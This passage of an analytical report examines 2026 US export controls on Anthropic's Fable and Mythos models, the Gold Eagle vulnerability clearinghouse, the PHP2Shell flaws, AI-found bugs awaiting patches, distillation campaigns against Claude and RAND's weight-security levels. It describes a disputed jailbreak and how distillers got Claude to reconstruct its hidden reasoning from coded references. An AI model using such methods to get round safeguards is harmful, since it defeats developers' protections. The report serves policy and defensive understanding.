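Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which the Fable jailbreak does not explain because Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. In his letter, he gave a different reason, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

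An official gave another reason in Axios' *Scoop* and said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That is a coherent reason for delay, since Mythos had found flaws in classified systems. But Anthropic could do very little about it, because a better classifier would not repair the Pentagon's computers.

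In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's favourable view of the original safeguards, unless the main worry was who had Mythos.

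### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

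On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable, so the more dangerous model came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about knowing who the users were.

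Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic were to "fail to adhere to its commitments", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

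Anthropic named no penalty for breaking the promises it published the same day, but that condition in Lutnick's letter effectively supplied one. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had an interest in the matter because it represented the customer suing the government, but the letter does omit these things.

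### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally makes general rules in public, but it can also privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world.

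Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither obviously justifies cutting off users such as a law office in Toronto.

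If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". If the water company's engineer were a Canadian on a temporary visa in Ohio, giving her controlled chip designs would legally be an export to Canada. It is much less clear that letting her ask Fable a question would also be an export.

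A remote user receives only the model's answers, not its source code or its weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, BIS also did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

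The government has two possible replies. The first is that a foreign developer could copy some of Fable's abilities without holding its weights, through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make access to object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to Fable a release either.

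Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some of the answers may be controlled technology. An exploit, for example, might count as information needed to use controlled hacking tools, and the user certainly receives it. This reply works better, but it supports a ban only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model. To justify the wider restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, so the argument again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

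The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest for ordinary users, who were nearly everyone affected. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority for the order plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

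Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. This was probably the quickest way to get its models back, but it left the government free to use the same legal theory against the next developer.

### GPT-5.6 and the lists of approved customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. The government had requested the limit, although OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI called the limit temporary and did not want it to become "the long-term default", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

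Reports of this case mention no export control letter or jailbreak. OpenAI agreed to a request from officials two weeks after its main rival lost its best models overnight.

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was using a programme called Gold Eagle to take over from Anthropic and OpenAI in deciding who gets early access to new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Under the June executive order, developers are supposed to help choose the trusted partners who get early access. If CNBC's sources are right, the programme gives the government more control than the order describes. The administration's later effort to keep unreleased models from British testers was also a request.

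### What can a developer refuse?

Formally, a developer can refuse almost everything. Executive Order 14409 creates no mandatory licence, and a company can decline to show officials a model or to wait 30 days. But according to S&P Global, Kessler warned in his July testimony that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model, and that developers now know it could use them on anyone who ignores the voluntary route. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Kahn (2026) concluded in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the United States has a licensing regime for frontier AI but doesn't want to admit it.

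The threat works because an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, while a lawsuit can take months. A company risks criminal penalties if it ignores the letter and loses sales every day it complies. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, at a valuation of $965 billion, which made a long dispute very risky.

Cooperating with the government did not protect Anthropic, either. The company had given the government early access to Fable and says it received approval. Officials replied that Anthropic had failed to honour the new executive order, and Fox Business reported that they had told the company this release would be the order's first test. But the order was a week old when Fable came out, and the framework it called for was not due until August, so there was not yet a procedure for Anthropic to follow.

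Developers have some bargaining power too, because the government uses these models to find flaws in its own networks and wants American companies to lead the world in AI. Rozenshtein points out that a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American industry. This may be part of why the controls ended within three weeks.

So an American developer can probably still decline to take part in testing, at some risk, but it cannot realistically keep a hosted model on the market once senior officials want it withdrawn.

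None of this works on open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The government can therefore act most forcefully against developers that keep control of their models. These are also the developers that can repair a safeguard or close an attacker's account. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit research group, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

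A government needs a way to stop a dangerous release quickly. If someone found a universal jailbreak for Fable and posted it online, it would make no sense to spend months consulting on a rule. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected to how officials used the power. The order gave the company no written evidence and no standard to meet, which is hard to defend. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

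### What foreign customers learned

Customers outside the United States lost Fable without warning and had no part in the talks that brought it back. Businesses that could switch to one of Anthropic's older models lost some quality but could keep working. Security teams had more to lose, as many of the organisations approved for Mythos were overseas and wanted to use it to find flaws in their own software. The approvals of 26 June covered only American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

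The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asks whether businesses abroad should rely on American AI at all, given how abruptly US policy can change. Spencer Fane gives more practical advice: contracts should say who pays if the government shuts down a model, and suppliers should show that they can switch to a substitute. These measures would help if a single model were shut down, but much less if the government restricted several American developers at once, as it did in late June.

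Allied governments have the same problem. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in how they regulate AI. At the time, Anthropic's best models were unavailable to nearly everyone in the room. In August, when Axios asked about access under the new American framework, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

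A hospital in Lyon that wants a model the US government cannot switch off could download an open-weight one, but it would take on other risks. The best open-weight models are Chinese, lag the leading models by several months and have weaker safeguards.

The next order might also cut off only foreign users. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes is a response to the June order. If the company knows which users are foreign, it could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. American customers would then have much less reason to complain, and the government could more easily keep the order in place.

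## Do the weaknesses that AI finds get fixed before attackers use them?

Many do not, because models now find flaws far faster than people can check them, write repairs and get users to install them. By September 2026, Anthropic's models had found roughly 26,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic had recorded 202 of them as fixed. In October, someone tried to exploit a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, four days before the repair came out.

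### The PHP flaws, from discovery to repair

PHP, which builds web pages on a server, limits how much memory each request can use. If a request hit the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who triggered this could run their own code on the server without logging in. A second flaw could let one request use memory left over from an earlier one. Researchers call the pair PHP2Shell.

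A person noticed the first flaw two years before anyone could exploit it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that in 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing a problem the auditors had found, a developer saw signs of the memory problem. The team suspected that an attacker could use it but found no way to.

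Every repair the security team considered had a drawback. Some might have broken existing websites or given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others would have required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay a "structural failure".

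On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, Patch the Planet. On 11 August Calif reported a way to run code on PHP servers, and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem. Wiz, another security firm, found a further line of attack on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. This is probably true of the working exploit, since the first known attack came two months later. But PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 and had lacked proof that it was urgent.

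The repair took 71 days from Calif's report. The plan was to give the repair to the largest web hosting companies first, so that much of the web would be safe before the public announcement on 22 October. Secrecy was important during this period. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises developers to announce only the date of a security release, because any hint about the flaw invites people to look for it.

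News of the flaws leaked two days early, when their catalogue numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. The team brought the release forward and published the fixes the next day, at 13:40 UTC according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that government agencies and media organisations were among those that took websites offline as a precaution.

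At least one attacker already knew about the flaw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempted attack on 17 October, three days before the leak. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) points out that the attacker had therefore either stolen the details or found the flaw independently.

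Accounts of what followed seem to conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass activity soon after the release, while SC Media UK's headline was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both could be right if most of the activity was probes and failed attempts. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of break-ins, concluded that the early distribution to hosting companies had worked, but that the world had also been lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit.

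A few skilled attackers could still have done serious damage. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and entered a network linked to the US government. If that is correct, a count of mass attacks leaves out the most important harm.

The first repair of PHP2Shell was also incomplete, and PHP's developers corrected it on 19 November when they patched seven more critical vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same route. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. This is hard to judge, because the shutdowns and early repairs that might look excessive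 now may be why so little happened.

### Why a repair also helps attackers

When developers release a patch, the new code that repairs a flaw, attackers can compare it with the old code to find where the flaw was. This used to take a specialist days or weeks. AI can now produce an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The security company OffSeq runs decoy servers that record attacks. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first request resembling an exploit arrived about seven hours after the catalogue numbers leaked. A different kind of attack first appeared less than three hours after the patches came out. The decoys cannot show whether either would have worked on a real server.

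Publishing a patch therefore increases the danger to anyone who installs it late, but users can't install it until it is published. As a compromise, the software industry usually withholds details of a flaw until 90 days after someone discovers it or, if a patch arrives sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. This gives users time to update, but a determined attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the patch alone.

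Some users cannot update easily. The PHP flaws affected versions as old as 5.4, but the main release fixed only versions 8.2 to 8.5, and OffSeq lists separate patches for only three older versions. A hospital whose booking system works only with PHP 5.6 would have to replace the system, rewrite it, or put some other protection in front of it. The hospital may need a year to raise the money for this, although AI can find a flaw in the system in an afternoon.

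### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April 2026 to offer Mythos Preview to organisations whose software many others depend on, so they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the partners' vulnerabilities had been fixed. These results came from Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5.

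Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published much more detail about that work. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. The table tracks those 6,202.

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Specialists had checked them | 1,752 |
| Specialists confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
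| Specialists agreed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Nobody had checked 175 of the 530 reports, because some maintainers asked to receive findings straight away. About nine in ten of the model's findings were real, but specialists downgraded nearly a third of those, so the checks were still needed.

Checking is slow because someone has to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity and look for an existing fix before Anthropic writes a detailed report. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, take two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity bug. If one volunteer received ten such reports and spent two weeks on each, one at a time, the last patch would be ready after 20 weeks, well past the usual 90 days. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

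Anthropic said the number of patches was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the work were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and maintainers had patched 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The 90 days for all of those had passed by late August, but in September the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes in Anthropic's records. Maintainers had received another 2,096 reports that had no confirmed fix, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245.

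The security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. "There's something fishy about the data," he wrote. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. Outsiders such as VulnCheck can use Anthropic's records to check the number of fixes, but not the thousands of findings that Anthropic has yet to report.

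Those unreported findings may not stay secret. Calif and OpenAI found the same PHP flaw on the same day, though the overlap is less surprising because both were working under the same programme. As more developers build models this capable, an attacker becomes more likely to find a flaw while it is still waiting to be reported.

Companies that repair their own code do much better. Customers using Anthropic's tool Claude Security, which ran on a less capable model than Mythos Preview, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. They could fix the code themselves, without having to persuade a volunteer to do it. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting the patches installed. It also works with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers deal with reports.

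### Who gets early access?

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it then admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Security professionals who do not qualify for Mythos can apply to the separate Cyber Verification Program to use Anthropic's other models without some of the cyber safeguards.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet instead brings in a security firm to do the audit, at least for PHP. The PHP Foundation also uses an OpenAI tool called Daybreak Red to check whether reported flaws and exploits are real. This arrangement suits a small project because it provides experienced people as well as a model. A bank with a large security team would probably prefer direct access to the model, so it would not have to show its code to an outside firm.

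The US government also has a say in who gets access, but it published no criteria with either the June executive order or the lists of Mythos customers that officials approved that month. An organisation left off the lists cannot tell whether officials thought it too small or too foreign, or had not heard of it. The choice of customers also affects competition, because a software company with early access can fix its products before its rivals know what to look for.

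Publishing the criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to do, would show rejected organisations what to improve and make favouritism easier to spot. A hostile government could set up a company to meet the published criteria, but officials could reduce that risk by keeping their background checks secret, as employers do with security clearances.

Deciding what the criteria should reward would be harder. PHP would rank near the top if officials favoured software that many people depend on, but low if they favoured organisations that can repair flaws quickly, because its team had left a known problem unresolved for two years. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing how serious the flaw was. Early access was not enough to solve the problem, which also required people with the time to agree on a repair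 and write it.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the US government's attempt to organise this work. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026 as the clearinghouse for software flaws that President Trump had ordered in June. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) and the Department of War (the Defense Department) run it with companies that volunteer. The law firm Steptoe notes that the order also gives the national cyber director and the head of the NSA places in the clearinghouse.

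Officials want it to stop organisations from duplicating one another's scans, confirm which reported flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and tell defenders what to do. CNBC's sources said it would also decide who gets early access to new models, but the White House (2026) did not mention this in its announcement.

Reports come in through VINCE, an existing platform for reporting software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs it for CISA. The institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automated tools and AI will analyse and rank the reports, then pass them to its CERT Coordination Center. Staff there can contact the software's makers and arrange for them to release a patch before the flaw's details are made public. CISA also expects the system to confirm flaws and remove duplicates.

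Removing duplicate reports is difficult. On 11 August, Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem in PHP, so a good system would have grouped their reports and saved the maintainers some work. But later reports described other ways to exploit the problem. If a system had discarded those later reports as duplicates, the developers might have blocked one method of attack and left another open. Officials have said little about how Gold Eagle makes these decisions.

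They have also said little about results. The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who had reviewed Amazon's findings about Fable, told the publication that officials should record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped."

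### Can Gold Eagle speed up repairs?

Experts doubt that Gold Eagle can coordinate much of the world's scanning. Moussouris pointed out that it can coordinate only organisations that take part, and that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's work.

Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the concern about maintainers needing help to check reports was "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become better at using models such as Mythos. The PHP team's experience suggests otherwise. Between 1 July and 21 October it published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains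 that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before reaching a verdict. Lorenc may be right about well-equipped companies, but anyone with a chatbot can send reports to a popular open-source project.

Gold Eagle could have a similar problem. Moussouris said that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for the analysts it would need, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The institute plans to use AI to sort reports, which would leave fewer for people to read. But someone still has to contact the developers, argue about severity and agree on a date, and AI does not yet do much of that.

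The shortage of people to write patches is even worse. The White House promised to use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests there will be little new money for maintainers. Gold Eagle could still help maintainers by telling them which flaws to repair first, since intelligence agencies know what foreign hackers are looking for. It could also tell users about a flaw and what they can do about it, which Lorenc considers an important job for government. For example, a water company that cannot patch a twenty-year-old control system could disconnect it from the internet if someone warned the company in time.

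Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies were already doing the job well and that the government had "no need" to step in. Several groups have started their own coordination projects, including IBM with Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA, the agency Congress had chosen to warn organisations about vulnerabilities. The administration has since cut CISA's staff. Moussouris also objected to the Treasury's leading role. She said researchers and software makers have built decades of trust with the CERT Coordination Center and have working relationships with CISA, but have no such ties to the Treasury.

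CISA responds that it helps run Gold Eagle and that the clearinghouse will supplement private efforts, not replace them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The Treasury's close ties to large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos, would be a good reason to put it in charge of banking flaws, but they don't explain why it should lead work on hospitals or web servers.

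Gold Eagle also creates a new risk, because an intruder who got into VINCE could find unpatched flaws in many products in one place. Moussouris called this "the bug jackpot". Officials can limit the danger by storing as little detail as possible and deleting it once users have installed the patch, but they need some detail to confirm that a flaw is real.

### What protects a company that shares information?

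A company that reports a flaw or an attack takes a legal risk, because a customer might use the report in a lawsuit or a journalist might request it under freedom of information law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that voluntarily share signs of an attack or methods of defence. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the act limits their liability for sharing, exempts the information from freedom of information requests and preserves legal privilege. It also restricts how regulators can use the information, according to the law firm Hunton.

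Under the Act, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. For example, an AI developer reporting someone who used its model to steal a hospital's records could include the attacker's internet address but would have to remove the patients' names. Agencies must also remove such details. In July 2025, Biometric Update reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that seven agencies were fully carrying out the law's requirements, including this duty. The audit predates Gold Eagle, so it does not show how well the clearinghouse handles personal data.

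It is less clear how confidential a report to Gold Eagle would be, because the White House set out no confidentiality terms when it announced the clearinghouse. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how it would protect companies. He wants Congress to strengthen the law to protect companies that report problems in good faith. The 2015 Act covers information about security vulnerabilities, so many reports should qualify for its protection if companies follow its rules. But companies may also worry about what the government will do with an unpatched flaw. The NSA takes part in the clearinghouse and also spies on foreign computers, and the July announcement contains no promise that the agency will not use what companies report.

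The Act may not last. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for only a few months at a time. The second extension ran until 30 September 2026. Shortly before that date, the House approved another, until 11 December (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). That extension would become law only if the Senate and the president also agreed, and even then companies would have less than a week of protection left as of 5 December.

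## How well are the models themselves protected from theft?

Anthropic and OpenAI can probably keep most criminals away from their models, but experts doubt the companies could stop a foreign intelligence service. Neither company has publicly reported the theft of a model's weights. Chinese companies have copied some of the models' abilities by sending them millions of questions, without breaking in.

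### What a thief could take

The weights are the most valuable target. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" because they contain the results of all the data, computing power and research that went into a model. To use them, a thief would need only enough computers to run the model and knowledge of its basic design, which the weights may reveal. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens.

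A developer could not enforce its safeguards on a stolen copy of its model, just as it can't on an open-weight model. Theft also undoes decisions about who can use a model, since a thief could run Mythos without Anthropic's approval, and no official could order the copy switched off.

A thief could also take the methods that developers use to train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee could give one away in a short conversation. The paper's main recommendation is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Someone who stole a method would still have to train a model, but could use the method for years, whereas stolen weights would soon fall behind newer models.

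Stolen passwords and access keys are less valuable in themselves than a model's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A customer's key gives access only to the hosted model, with its safeguards, and the developer can cancel it. An employee's password is more dangerous because it might help a thief reach the weights.

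### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a common way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A rival could also send Claude 100,000 programming problems and train its own model to produce similar answers. The rival would never see Claude's weights and could only imitate some of its abilities. It would need its own computers for the training, and Anthropic could cut off the rival's access if it noticed.

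Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so companies there go through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that a single request usually looks innocent, so the company looks for patterns, such as hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times.

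The table shows the largest campaigns for which Anthropic has given figures. An exchange is one request and its answer. The figures come from Anthropic's February disclosure, a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare reported on, and Anthropic's September report.

| Company accused | Period in which Anthropic counted | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
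| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals cannot be added. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the figure Anthropic reported in February, though some of the increase may be due to better detection.

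According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed its answers off as their own models' work and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Some of the forwarded requests contained people's names and email addresses, and one customer's included working passwords for a Russian government database.

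The two companies particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, because it is useful for training. Anthropic hides this text and sends the customer a coded reference to it. The companies saved the reference and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning in a new session. Anthropic is working on new defences against this.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. In July its president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models to build Kimi K3 (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September OpenAI was publicly accusing Moonshot of widespread distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

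### How much has distillation helped China?

US officials think distillation has helped Chinese AI developers a great deal. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and call the practice the "critical core" of how those companies develop models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by two committee chairmen, who concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

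The public evidence does not establish how much distillation has improved Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. A count of exchanges shows how much material a company collected, but not how much its model improved. The advisory's dates are also imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That is possible, but Fable 5 came out in June and was offline for much of that month, and Kimi K3 followed in July, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to do this.

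Even partial copying is a security risk, because Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Anthropic found in experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Blocking questions about hacking is therefore not enough to keep hacking skills from a rival. In September Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Mythos in hacking ability, Ruberry reported. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos itself, which is not available to the public.

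The three agencies advise developers to detect suspicious accounts, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data, but could also harm an honest customer. For example, a hospital that sends 50,000 similar letters to be summarised might look like a distiller, and could not tell that its summaries had become less accurate.

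### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff or breaking in with weapons, and grouped the defences into five levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
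|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second login step besides a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, and a record of every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
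| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Specialised buildings and equipment that take years to plan |

A model's weights are easier to protect because they are large files. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying all of them would take about 23 days, and security staff would have a good chance of noticing. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a storage drive, so level 4 also includes physical guards and checks on staff.

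RAND intended the levels as guidance, not a formal standard, so two reviewers could rate the same company differently. Even a company that clearly reached level 3 would be poorly protected against the leading state hackers, who can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 is meant to stop.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's security scale (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The ratings came from two unnamed people (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), but they fit with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the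 company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques.

Developers have reasons for not moving to level 4 or 5 immediately. Rosen told the Financial Times that they would need to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive material, which could slow their research. A company that did this alone might fall behind its competitors, which is a good argument for requiring every developer to take these steps. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

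### What intruders have reached so far

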